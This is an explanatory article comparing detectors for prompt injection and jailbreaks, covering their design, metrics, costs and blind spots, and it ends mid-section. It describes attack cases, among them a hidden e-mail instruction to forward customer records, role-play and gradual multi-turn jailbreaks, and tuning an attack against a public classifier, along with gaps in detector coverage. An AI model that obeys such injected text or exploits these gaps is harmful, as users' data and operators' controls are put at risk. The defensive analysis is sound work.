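# Running a cheap prompt-injection detector before a heavier jailbreak detector: how the layers combine and what they miss

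## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the detectors that screen for them

A guard pipeline is a set of detectors that check the text going into and out of a large language model, plus a rule for acting on their results, for example by blocking a message. Companies put guard pipelines around chatbots, e-mail assistants and coding agents because users and outsiders can trick the models in these products into doing harm. In one common arrangement, a small, fast detector first looks for prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. A larger, slower detector then looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make the model produce what its rules forbid.

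### What the model reads and writes

The model receives one long sequence of text from several sources. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write this context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. The system prompt, s, comes first and contains the application developer's standing instructions. The user's message is u. Everything else is data, d, which includes web pages, documents, e-mails and tool results. The model should follow the instructions in s and u, and treat d only as material to work on.

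The model outputs either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, such as searching a database or sending an e-mail. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the result to the model as new data, and the loop repeats until the task ends. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes agents in terms of this loop and warns that software may execute, without human supervision, a command the model has built.

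This design does not enforce the ranking of developer over user over data. Text from all three reaches the model as tokens, and any token can influence what the model does next. Vendors state in their documents that tool outputs and retrieved pages have no authority, but a model has to learn that rule in training. Damianakis and Psounis cite measurements in which widely used models did not reliably separate instructions from data.

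### Who attacks, through which text, and who bears the harm

In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who writes a message to get around the restrictions that the developer built into the model. NIST therefore treats a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", its term for any attack in which the attacker is the system's primary user. Jailbreaks mostly harm other people, because the forbidden output would help someone hurt them.

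In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who may never touch the application. He plants instructions in something the model will read later, such as an e-mail or a web page. The victim is typically the user, whose data is leaked or whose tools are used against him. One disclosed case, EchoLeak, extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything.

Direct prompt injection is hard to classify because the user attacks through his own message, as in a jailbreak, but overrides the application's rules. For example, a user might force a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor, which harms the shop without any failure of safety training. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, text that overrides an application's or a user's instructions. Under these definitions, neither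 class contains the other. A role-play trick sent to a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there are no instructions to override, while a message that overrides the system prompt to extract dangerous content is both a jailbreak and an injection.

A detector that sees only a sentence cannot always tell whether it is an attack, however well it is trained, because the same sentence can be legitimate in another context. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document containing a sentence that asks the reader to send a completed report to a given address. If the user asked for a summary, the assistant should report the sentence, not obey it. If the user told the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate command. The paper also describes an e-mail asking for details of a stock-market listing, which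 may be routine from a colleague but an attack from a stranger.

### Why a detector's name is a poor guide

The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained early on that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Since then the definitions have, if anything, diverged further. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) reserves the term injection for instructions that arrive through external data, which excludes direct injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the security organisation OWASP, uses the term more broadly, to include user prompts that alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. According to *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), the same 2025 OWASP list describes jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection.

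Datta and Rajasekar (2025) define the terms differently in *JavelinGuard*. They classify an explicit order to disregard earlier instructions as a jailbreak, and deceptive commands embedded in otherwise harmless text as an injection. Damianakis and Psounis would count that explicit order as an injection whenever there is an application's or a user's instruction for it to override. Two teams could therefore label the same message differently while each correctly follows its own definition.

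Products also use the terms inconsistently. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, the documentation for one of the company's ready-made checks, lists prompt injection first among the things the check identifies. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a separate check that covers only tool calls and their outputs, which it compares with the user's goal. So the jailbreak check has to catch any override attempt that a user types into the chat box. Mend's "PromptInjection" classifier has nearly the same name as OpenAI's second check, but it screens user messages and external content before the model responds and does not run on the model's output.

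Guardrails AI lists its *Prompt Injection Detector* (2025) under the type "Jailbreaking", and its description of an injection attempt includes emotional blackmail and requests for harmful actions, which most researchers would call jailbreaking. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* defines the two attacks separately but labels both "malicious". Its predecessor had a separate injection label, which Meta removed for simplicity. Datta and Rajasekar wrote in 2025 that no existing solution distinguished the two classes, which is a fair description of most of the market but overlooks Meta's older label. Microsoft calls its two risks "user prompt attacks" and "indirect attacks", so a developer at least knows where the text comes from.

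The data sets behind such products are also inconsistent. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than twenty public collections of prompt injections and found no standard set of attack categories in any of them. Anyone choosing a detector therefore has to ask which text it scans and what its makers trained or prompted it to flag. By those criteria, a narrow injection detector scans only for injection attacks, often only in tool traffic, while a jailbreak detector scans more broadly for attempts to defeat the model's own rules, whatever the vendor calls it.

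### Four inspection points and a support assistant

A detector can check text at four inspection points in an application that uses tools: the user message, the tool call, the tool result and the model's reply. Microsoft builds its Foundry platform around these four, which it calls "intervention points", and Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* offers the same set. An application may not use all four, even if its platform supports them. In Foundry, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on its underlying model, so if the agent's guardrail has no control at tool calls and tool results, that traffic passes unscanned.

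A support assistant at an online shop might read the shop's e-mail, query the order database and send messages to customers and staff. Four cases show where evidence of an attack on it can appear.

In the first, a customer asks where a parcel is, and the assistant looks up the order and answers. Nobody is attacking, so a detector that flags any part of this exchange has raised a false alarm.

In the next example, an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and one message from a stranger contains instructions to forward customer records to an outside address, hidden in a part that the mail program does not display. The employee's request is harmless, but the attack enters through a tool result. If the model follows the instructions, it makes a tool call that sends the records out. The summary may still look normal, because some injections, which Chang and colleagues class as "task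 preserving", are designed to leave the user's task intact.

In the role-play request, a user asks the assistant to play a fictional character who would explain something the model's rules forbid. No tool is involved. The attempt is in the user message, and if the model complies, the harm is in its reply.

The last case is a damaging database command. An employee asks the assistant to remove a duplicate customer entry, and the model writes a command that would delete the entire customer table. This may be a mistake or the result of an attack. NIST lists running an attacker's database queries through an agent among the possible aims of direct prompting. The command would do the same damage either way, and the clearest place to stop it is at the tool call, before the database runs it.

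A detector that scans only user messages will miss the poisoned e-mail, and one that scans only tool traffic will miss the role-play request. OpenAI's agent framework divides the work along these lines, running the injection check before and after each tool call and the jailbreak check, among others, on text entering and leaving the agent. If the database command is a mistake, it fits neither definition of an attack. OpenAI's injection check might still stop it, because that check also flags harmful operations that the user did not request.

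### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give text a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious text. The operator sets a threshold, and the detector flags whatever scores above it. Mend's default is 0.6, OpenAI's sample configurations use 0.7 and Guardrails AI's default is 0.8. These thresholds are a poor guide to which detector is stricter, since each detector has its own scale.

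Suppose the support assistant handles 1,000 inputs in a day, of which 40 are attacks and 960 are harmless. A detector flags 30 of the attacks and 48 of the harmless inputs.

| Measure | Meaning | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of attacks that the detector flags | 30 of 40 | 75% |
| Miss rate | share of attacks that it lets through | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless inputs that it flags | 48 of 960 | 5% |
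| Flag rate | share of all inputs that it flags | 78 of 1,000 | 7.8% |
| Precision | share of flagged inputs that are attacks | 30 of 78 | 38% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 60 ÷ (60 + 48 + 10) | 0.51 |

Recall is measured only on attacks and the false-positive rate only on harmless inputs, so neither changes merely because attacks become more or less common, but precision and F1 do. Given 500 attacks and 500 harmless inputs, the same detector flags 375 of the attacks and 25 of the harmless inputs. Its precision rises to 94% and its F1 to 0.83, although the detector itself has not improved. OpenAI tested both its checks on samples in which half the cases were attacks. Of the nine test sets that Datta and Rajasekar used, four contain no attacks, and in the other five the share of attacks ranges from 2% in ToxicChat to 100% in garak. On a set made up entirely of attacks, any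 detector that flags anything has perfect precision, and its false-positive rate is undefined.

Attacks can be far rarer in real traffic than in ToxicChat. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found a little over 12,000 injections, roughly one per 100,000 addresses. At that rate, the detector in the table would raise about 5,000 false alarms for every injection present, and it would have a 75% chance of catching that injection.

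ROC AUC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting as half, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For example, if three attacks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and two harmless inputs score 0.4 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the ROC AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

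An operator has to run the detector at one threshold, and a detector with a good ROC AUC may have no usable threshold. OpenAI reports a ROC AUC of 0.928 for its jailbreak check with the default model, gpt-4.1-mini, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate is zero. Precision is 0.968 at 90% recall and falls to 0.500 at 95%, which is what a detector would get by flagging everything in a sample that is half jailbreaks. This is probably because the model outputs only a few distinct confidence values, so the threshold can move only in large jumps. The ROC AUC would be badly misleading for a pipeline that must keep its false-positive rate under 1%.

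### Why operators use more than one detector

Operators layer detectors because they do not expect any single defence to hold. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that prompt injection is "not solvable, only containable", and note that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said as much publicly since late 2025. Detectors are also specialised. In the support assistant, a detector built for tool results may be useless against role-play, and vice versa. A second detector can cover an inspection point or a type of attack that the first ignores, and it may catch an attack that the first read and misjudged. Large detectors also cost money and delay every message they read, so an operator who cannot afford to run one on all traffic has an incentive to put a small, fast detector in front of it.

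## Narrow injection detectors: what they read and how they decide

Products described as injection detectors work in very different ways. Some match text against fixed patterns, some run a small trained classifier, and some prompt a full language model to classify the text. NVIDIA, Meta and OpenAI each document one of these designs in enough detail to follow it from input to decision.

### Pattern rules for code in the model's output

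NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a software library for building guard pipelines (version 0.24.1 as of July 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*). It uses "injection" in the older software-security sense of hostile code that enters a program through a field meant for data. The library's injection detector checks the model's output for such code before a database, browser or code interpreter can run it.

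The detector uses YARA, a pattern-matching tool that many security teams already know. A YARA rule lists strings or binary patterns and includes a Boolean expression that specifies which of them must appear. According to NVIDIA's *Agentic Security*, the library comes with four families of rules, and the operator chooses among them based on where the model's output goes next.

| Rule family | What it matches | When NVIDIA recommends it |
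|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | database commands | the output becomes part of a database query |
| Code injection | Python code | the output goes to a code interpreter or into another function |
| Template injection | commands in Jinja, a language for filling in page templates | Jinja renders the output |
| Cross-site scripting | Markdown and JavaScript that a reader's browser could act on | the output appears directly as HTML or Markdown |

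When a rule matches, the operator's settings determine whether the library rejects the whole reply and gives the user a refusal that names the rule, or omits the matching text and passes on the rest. NVIDIA recommends rejection for production systems. The code reference, NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.injection_detection.actions*, lists a third action that would make the detected code harmless, but selecting it only produces an error. The detector returns a yes-or-no flag, the text and the names of the matching rules. It has no score to set a threshold on, so an operator can make it stricter or looser only by editing the rules.

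Pattern matching needs no language model, so it takes the least compute of the three designs, and security staff can read a rule to see why it fired. But it raises false alarms on legitimate code. In NVIDIA's tutorial *Detecting Injection Attacks with Guardrails*, a user asks for a Python script that fetches weather data, and the library blocks the reply because the default rules cover Python that uses networking. That rule would make a coding assistant nearly unusable, but it would rarely block a legitimate reply from the shop's support assistant, which has no reason to write Python.

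The check is also easy to leave off by accident. An operator has to choose the rules and the action, and also add the detector to the list of checks that run on output. The example configuration in *Agentic Security* omits that last step, and the sample reply below it contains a complete weather script. In the tutorial, which includes the step, the library blocked a nearly identical request. The missing step is the most likely explanation for the difference.

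The detector reads only what the model writes, so the poisoned e-mail in the support assistant's inbox reaches the model unchecked. The library's ordinary input checks don't help either, because NVIDIA warns in *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* that tool results skip them and are trusted by default. In NVIDIA's example, a customer record contained a threatening phrase, and the model repeated it to the user when only the input checks were on. Adding an output check blocked the reply, but that check was a language model prompted to look for offensive content, not a YARA rule.

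NVIDIA has added a local check for incoming text that an attacker has padded or repeated to crowd out the system prompt. It flags text that is longer than 5,000 characters, too repetitive or too low in information per character. It would not flag a short, well-written instruction in an e-mail, which has none of these features. The check covers user messages and retrieved documents, but not tool results.

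Tool calls can also bypass the YARA rules. In IORails, an experimental second engine for the library, a reply containing only tool calls skips the checks on output text, according to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*. IORails has two other checks for tool traffic. One confirms that a call names a tool the application has declared and supplies arguments in the right format, and the other confirms that a tool result answers an earlier call. Neither checks whether the content is dangerous. If the support assistant's database tool accepts any query as a string, a command to delete one duplicate entry and a command to delete the whole customer table would both pass.

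The YARA rules protect the systems behind the model without inferring what the user or an attacker wants. They find no match when a role-play request leads to a forbidden explanation in ordinary prose.

### A small classifier that looks for override attempts

Meta's Prompt Guard is a classifier for input text. This small neural network reads a string and gives a probability for each of a few labels. It cannot write text or carry out instructions.

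The first version, from July 2024, labelled text as benign, injection or jailbreak. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024) defines "injection" as any command that seems out of place or addresses a language model, such as a line on a web page asking the assistant to favour one product. "Jailbreak" covers only explicit attempts to override the system prompt or the model's training. An injected text that uses a jailbreaking technique is labelled a jailbreak, so the label cannot be used to tell whether the attack comes from the user or a third party.

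Meta advised developers to filter users' messages with the jailbreak label alone, and third-party content with both labels. Users routinely give assistants commands, so a detector that flagged every command would make the product useless. Meta expects no "prompt-like" content in third-party text. The classifier receives only the string, so the developer has to account for where it came from by choosing which labels to act on.

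Prompt Guard 2, released under a licence dated April 2025, has no injection label because the old one was "too broad to be useful" in practice, according to Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*. The new classifier treats text as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override instructions the model has already received, regardless of whether the text is harmful or likely to work. That rule is easier to apply consistently, but it can miss injections in tool traffic. For example, an e-mail asking the assistant to forward customer records might not contain an override, in which case it would fall outside the new definition, even though the old injection label was made to cover such requests.

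Prompt Guard 2 is therefore not an injection detector in the strict sense, since it also covers jailbreaks. An operator can still use it as one by running it only on tool results, and its target is narrow in another way, because it looks for a single kind of behaviour. Meta offers it in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, and published these figures for them and for the first version:

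| Measure | Prompt Guard 1 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate, English | 21.2% | 97.5% | 88.7% |
| ROC AUC, English | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| ROC AUC, several languages | 0.983 | 0.995 | 0.942 |
| Time to classify 512 tokens | 92.4 ms | 92.4 ms | 19.3 ms |
| Attacks prevented on AgentDojo at a 3% loss of utility | 67.6% | 81.2% | 78.4% |

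Meta measured the times on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The 22M model is almost five times as fast as the larger one, but it does noticeably worse outside English. Microsoft, which makes the underlying DeBERTa networks, has no multilingual version in that size.

The recall and AUC figures come from a private test of direct jailbreaks, not injections. The AgentDojo row is more relevant to an operator who wants to screen tool results. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent carries out office, travel and banking tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data its tools return. Meta compared the detectors at settings that reduced the agent's success at its real tasks by 3%. Under that condition, three competing detectors, from ProtectAI, Deepset and LLM Warden, prevented between 12.9% and 22.2% of attacks. The first version of Prompt Guard was also tested directly on indirect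 injection in 2024, and caught 71.4% of a set of difficult cases at a false-positive rate of 1.0%. Meta's card for Prompt Guard 2 gives no matching figure, so the rise in recall from 21.2% to 97.5% may not hold for e-mails and web pages that contain injected instructions.

The ROC AUC barely moved despite that jump because Prompt Guard 1 already ranked most attacks above most harmless prompts. However, it gave a few harmless prompts very high scores. To keep the false-positive rate at 1%, the operator had to set the threshold above nearly all of those scores, and most attacks scored below it. Meta's 2024 model card lists 97.5% recall for the same model on another set of unfamiliar jailbreaks, but at a false-positive rate of 3.9%.

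Meta credits the improvement to a change in training. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each label and then turns the logits into probabilities. With two logits, z₁ for benign and z₂ for malicious, the standard definition of an input's energy is

E = −log(e^z₁ + e^z₂),

so an input that produces one very large logit has a large negative energy. With logits of 8 and −2, the energy is about −8 and the probability of "benign" is 99.995%. With logits of 2 and −1, the energy is about −2 and the probability is 95%. Both verdicts are correct for a harmless prompt, but Meta's modified training objective adds a penalty for large negative energies on harmless examples, which favours the second. The classifier then has less reason to memorise what the harmless examples in its training data looked like. Meta reports that text resembling known attacks now gets the highest scores even when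 the surrounding data are unfamiliar. Meta also changed how the classifier divides text into tokens, because attackers could disguise an attack by adding spaces or breaking up words.

### What happens to a long document

Both versions of Prompt Guard read at most 512 tokens at a time, which is less than about a page of English. Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and classifying them in parallel. The application then treats the document as an attack if the detector labels any segment malicious.

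Splitting a document into segments raises its overall false-positive rate. If each harmless segment has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the segments are independent, the chance that a document of n segments triggers at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 3.9% for a 2,000-token e-mail, which needs four segments, and 18% for a 10,000-token web page, which needs 20. Segments of one document resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but the false-positive rate for long pages will still be higher than the 1% in Meta's table.

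A cut can also split an attack so that each half looks harmless. Overlapping the segments reduces this risk but requires more classifications. If each segment starts 256 tokens after the start of the previous one, the 10,000-token page needs 39 classifications, which again raises the chance of a false alarm.

Even with the full text as input, Prompt Guard has no information about what the user asked for or what the model will do next. It also does not check the database command that would delete the customer table unless the operator passes that command to it. Even then, a destructive command contains no attempt to override instructions for it to detect.

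Meta makes a reasonable case for using the classifier despite these limits. Unmotivated attackers tend to reuse familiar techniques, which the classifier catches, and a more capable attacker has to find text that gets past the classifier and still works on the model behind it. In 2024 Meta added that elaborate prompts written to get past a model's safety training tend to be easier for the classifier to detect. The argument is weaker against an attacker who prepares specifically for Prompt Guard. Meta acknowledges that, because the model is public, such an attacker can run a copy and adjust the attack until it passes.

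### A judge that compares tool traffic with the user's goal

OpenAI's Prompt Injection Detection uses an LLM judge (a general language model prompted to decide whether something is an attack) to make the comparison with the user's goal. It does not search for typical attack wording.

Before the software executes a tool call from the assistant's model, the judge receives the call, the user's goal and up to ten turns of recent conversation. It returns a yes-or-no verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the check blocks the call if the confidence reaches the operator's threshold. If the call goes ahead, the judge checks the tool's result in the same way before the model reads it.

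OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks about the weather in Tokyo. The check allows a call to a weather service but blocks a call to wire money, because wiring money doesn't fit the user's goal. It also blocks a weather result that includes the user's bank balance, even though the balance contains no instruction. It allows clumsy or incomplete work as long as the action plausibly helps with the request.

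This design can tell whether a call serves the user's request, which the other two cannot. In the support assistant, the employee asked for a summary of the morning's mail, which doesn't require sending customer records to an outside address. The judge can catch the attack at that point even if the hidden instructions looked innocent when the e-mail came in.

Comparing actions with the user's goal can miss some attacks. An attacker might change only a detail of the requested action, such as the recipient of an e-mail that the user wanted to send. The call is still related to the goal, so the judge can detect the change only if the conversation contains the right address. If an injection only distorts the summary that the assistant writes, no suspicious tool call follows, and only the check on the tool result can catch it.

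When the judge flags a call or result, the software by default blocks it but lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*. An operator can set it to stop the whole run instead. If the check itself fails, for example because the model name is invalid, the software by default lets the traffic through as if the judge had found nothing. The tool checks in NVIDIA's IORails instead block a request when they hit an error.

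### What 97 harmless examples can show

OpenAI has published two sets of results for this check. In the November 2025 version of its documentation, the test used 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, half of them with misaligned actions. The default model, gpt-4.1-mini, had a recall of 98.6% at a 1% false-positive rate. In the March 2026 version, the same model had a recall of zero at that false-positive rate, even though its ROC AUC was 0.9865, only slightly below the 0.993 in the older test.

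Most of the contrast comes from the new test data. OpenAI took 1,046 samples from AgentDojo, 949 with an attack and 97 without, and added 537 synthetic attacks. One false alarm among 97 harmless samples is a rate of 1.03%, so "recall at a 1% false-positive rate" here means recall with no false alarms. The older test had 500 harmless samples, which allowed five. A recall of zero means that at least one harmless sample got a confidence as high as any attack did, so any threshold that excluded it would also miss every attack.

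The default model, gpt-4.1-mini, is a much more useful detector than the zero suggests. In the same table, OpenAI reports a precision of 0.9986 at 95% recall. With 1,486 attacks in the combined data, that precision fits two false alarms. One would have put it at 0.9993 or higher, and three would have put it at 0.998 or lower. So the model probably caught at least 95% of the attacks while flagging two of the 97 harmless samples, or about 2%.

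The 97 harmless samples are too few to show whether the detector is good enough for a busy application. Two false alarms in 97 are compatible with a true rate from well under 1% to about 7%. Even zero false alarms would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about 3%. An assistant that makes thousands of tool calls a day needs a test on a much larger sample of its own harmless traffic. The AgentDojo attacks also all used one template, so high recall on them is weak evidence that the detector would catch attacks written differently.

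### Why a narrow detector may not be cheap

OpenAI's check covers fewer cases than Prompt Guard 2, because it doesn't examine conversations without tools, yet it is far slower. OpenAI reports a median time of 1,481 milliseconds for the default model, and one request in twenty took longer than 2,563 milliseconds. That median is 16 times Meta's figure for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and 77 times its figure for the smaller one. These ratios are rough because the two companies measured different things on different equipment, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

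The delay also grows with each tool call, because the judge runs before and after every one. A task with five calls in a row needs ten verdicts, which would take about 15 seconds at the median time per verdict. A larger judge takes longer. With GPT-5, the check caught 58% of attacks with no false alarms on the newer test, but the median time was 3.994 seconds.

The current default may be somewhat faster than these numbers. The newer documentation includes an option, now on by default, to leave out the judge's written reasoning, which OpenAI says cuts median latency by 40% on average. OpenAI probably did not measure latency again for the newer table, because the figures for its four models are identical to those in the older one. Even a 40% reduction would leave the default model at nearly 900 milliseconds.

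A detector's cost depends mainly on how it reaches a verdict, while its narrowness depends on which text it reads and which attacks it looks for. Prompt Guard 2 is fairly broad and cheap to run, and OpenAI's injection check is narrow and expensive. OpenAI's Jailbreak check uses the same default model as the injection check, so running the injection check first puts a narrower detector first but not a cheaper one. Replacing the injection check with Prompt Guard 2 would save time, but the pipeline would lose the comparison with the user's goal, which is the injection check's main advantage.

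### Open detectors on e-mails, tables and function calls

Detector makers usually choose their own tests, so outside comparisons are valuable. Mozilla.ai built a tool for trying out open-source guardrails and used it in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* to test ten small injection classifiers. The post does not cover Prompt Guard. It is undated but cites material from June 2025, so it was written then or later.

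Mozilla.ai tested the detectors on 11,250 e-mails and 22,550 tables from BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections hidden in realistic documents. BIPIA contains no harmless examples, so Mozilla.ai added 11,248 harmless prompts from another collection, WildGuardMix. The post reports precision and recall, which we can use to calculate how many harmless prompts each detector flagged. For example, PIGuard caught 96% of the e-mail attacks, or 10,800, with a precision of 0.79, so it must have flagged about 2,900 harmless prompts, or 26% of them. The last column below shows the results of this calculation for six of the ten detectors.

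| Detector | Recall on e-mails | Recall on tables | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | about 26% |
| Deepset | 100% | 100% | about 56% |
| Pangolin | 67% | 77% | about 32% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | about 6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 58% | 4% | about 25% |
| Harm Guard | 46% | 9% | about 1% |

Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard performed well and was permissive enough towards harmless prompts. Its recall was good, but it flagged a quarter of harmless text, which is too much for blocking messages in most products. This problem is hard to see from the F1 scores in the post because attacks made up half the e-mail test and two thirds of the table test. A detector that flagged every input would have scored 0.67 on e-mails and 0.80 on tables, the same as Pangolin.

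Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in e-mails but only 2% of those in tables, although both tests used the same harmless prompts. An operator who had tested it only on e-mails would have had no reason to expect this failure when the assistant began to read spreadsheets.

All the false-alarm figures are uncertain for tool traffic because the test put attacks in e-mails and tables but used chatbot prompts as harmless examples. A detector might have separated the two partly by format, or it might behave better on a harmless e-mail than on a harmless prompt. Still, the figures help explain Meta's finding that Deepset prevented only 13.5% of attacks on AgentDojo. A detector that catches every attack by flagging more than half of harmless text loses most of its recall when it is allowed to reduce the agent's performance by only 3%.

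Mozilla.ai also tested two small LLM judges, FlowJudge and GLIDER, on 13,054 function calls (also known as tool calls). The judges had to decide whether each call named an existing function, suited the user's request and had enough parameters. Their F1 scores were low, at 0.09 for FlowJudge and 0.38 for GLIDER. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised FlowJudge's score to 0.5, but its verdicts then varied between runs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two sets of verdicts are identical, was only about 0.26 between runs. For one correct call, FlowJudge gave a failing score twice and a passing score once, and its written explanations contradicted themselves.

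These results do not show that OpenAI's check would fail in the same way. Mozilla.ai points out that neither small judge was built for function calls, and the test covered faulty calls, not attacks. It counted a missing parameter as an error, while OpenAI's judge is supposed to ignore clumsy work and look for actions the user never wanted. But the test does suggest that an operator cannot cut the cost of goal-checking simply by swapping in a small judge model. Its rankings may no longer hold because, according to the post, newer detectors have since appeared, including a second version of Sentinel.

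## Broader jailbreak detectors and why they cost more

A jailbreak detector has a harder task than most narrow injection detectors. NVIDIA's YARA rules look for hostile code and Prompt Guard 2 looks for explicit attempts to override instructions, so both can often classify a single short piece of text. The role-play request to the support assistant may contain neither. A novelist writing a villain's dialogue could send almost the same message, and a fraud investigator training new staff could ask how a scam works. The wording alone doesn't show whether the sender is trying to get around the model's rules.

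Some jailbreaks are visible only across several messages. A user may start with a harmless question about a story and ask for slightly more technical detail each time, so that no single message looks like an attack. To catch this, a detector has to reread the earlier messages along with the newest one, which takes more computing time and usually a larger model.

### Adversarial intent and harmful content

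OpenAI's Jailbreak check looks for attempts to manipulate the model into producing restricted output, such as role-play, disguised wording, emotional pressure or a gradual build-up over several turns. It does not look for harmful content as such. OpenAI's example is a plain request for bomb-making instructions, which the check should not flag because the user hasn't tried to disguise or justify it. OpenAI leaves that request to a separate check called Moderation.

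Manipulation can also occur without dangerous content. A customer might invent an emergency to make the shop's assistant reveal its system prompt. The answer wouldn't physically hurt anyone, but the customer is trying to get around a restriction, which the Jailbreak check is meant to detect.

An operator who runs only this kind of detector therefore relies on the model itself to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. NVIDIA similarly offers separate models for content safety, topic control and jailbreak detection. However, researchers also call products such as Llama Guard and WildGuard "jailbreak guardrails", and these judge whether a prompt or reply is harmful. Letting the bomb request through counts as a miss for WildGuard but is correct for OpenAI's Jailbreak check, so their miss rates are not directly comparable.

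### A judge that rereads the conversation

The Jailbreak check is an LLM judge that reads the user's latest input with up to ten turns of the conversation. Like OpenAI's injection check, it returns a verdict and a confidence score, which the software compares with the operator's threshold. OpenAI suggests starting at 0.7, raising it to 0.8–0.9 if the check flags too many edgy but harmless prompts, and lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler attempts. OpenAI also warns that smaller models may need higher thresholds because their confidence scores are noisier.

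If a conversation has 30 turns of equal length and the judge runs at every turn with a ten-turn window, it reads 255 turns in total, 8.5 times as many as a detector that reads each turn once. An operator can avoid the rereading by setting the window to a single turn, but the judge then can't detect a gradual build-up. A ten-turn window still misses anything the user set up more than ten turns back.

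OpenAI tested the check on a pool of 31,106 conversations. Of these, 18,673 were jailbreaks from three existing collections, and three quarters of the jailbreaks came from just one of them, the Red Queen corpus. The other 12,433 were harmless. OpenAI drew 4,000 conversations at random, half of them jailbreaks, and OpenAI reports these results for four models:

| Judge model | ROC AUC | Precision at 95% recall | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Median time | 95th-percentile time |
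|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 2,998 ms | 4,204 ms |
| gpt-5 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 7,370 ms | 12,218 ms |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.928 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 1,538 ms | 2,089 ms |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.813 | 0.832 | 0.000 | 7,055 ms | 11,579 ms |

The default model has a workable setting despite its recall of zero. At 90% recall its precision is 0.968, which means about 60 false alarms among the 2,000 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 3%. The support assistant from the first section gets 960 harmless inputs a day, so at that rate the check would wrongly flag about 29 of them. By the same calculation, gpt-4.1 raised one to three false alarms in 2,000 while catching at least 95% of the jailbreaks.

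The better judge takes about twice as long, but a slower model isn't necessarily better. gpt-5-mini's median time is more than four times the default model's, yet its precision at 95% recall implies that it flags nearly a fifth of the harmless conversations. Even the default model takes about 17 times as long as Meta reports for the larger Prompt Guard 2, roughly the same ratio as for the injection check. The times for both checks were probably measured before the current default setting, which is faster because it leaves out the judge's written reasoning.

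### How the harmless conversations may flatter the scores

OpenAI made the harmless half of the test from WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts. It kept only prompts labeled as neither adversarial nor harmful, and had gpt-4.1 expand each one into a five-turn dialogue.

This selection leaves out the harmless inputs that a jailbreak detector is most likely to get wrong. A novelist's request for a criminal's monologue may look adversarial, so OpenAI's filter would probably have removed it. The filter also removed plainly worded harmful requests, which the check is supposed to let through. Even if the judge wrongly flagged every such request as a jailbreak, these scores would not change. The test's false-positive rates are therefore closer to what an operator would see on very ordinary traffic than on fiction, security work or medical questions.

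The synthetic dialogues might also have made the two halves easy to tell apart for reasons unrelated to jailbreaking. One model, gpt-4.1, wrote all the harmless conversations to a fixed length, while the jailbreaks came from elsewhere, so a judge could have picked up on the difference in style. gpt-4.1 was also the best judge of the harmless dialogues, which may be a coincidence, but ruling out an advantage would require a test on real conversations. Its near-perfect result shows that it can separate these attacks from bland conversation, but is weaker evidence that it can tell an attacker from a novelist.

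### NVIDIA's statistical rules

NeMo Guardrails, the NVIDIA library described in the last section, lets an operator detect jailbreaks with a pair of statistical rules, a trained classifier, or both. It can also prompt a language model to judge whether each message is safe, an option called "self check input". NVIDIA's tutorial *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents the statistical rules as a cheap, fast alternative to self check input.

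Both rules use perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, the standard definition is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary prose has low perplexity and random characters have very high perplexity. NeMo Guardrails computes it with GPT-2 Large, an old and fairly small language model.

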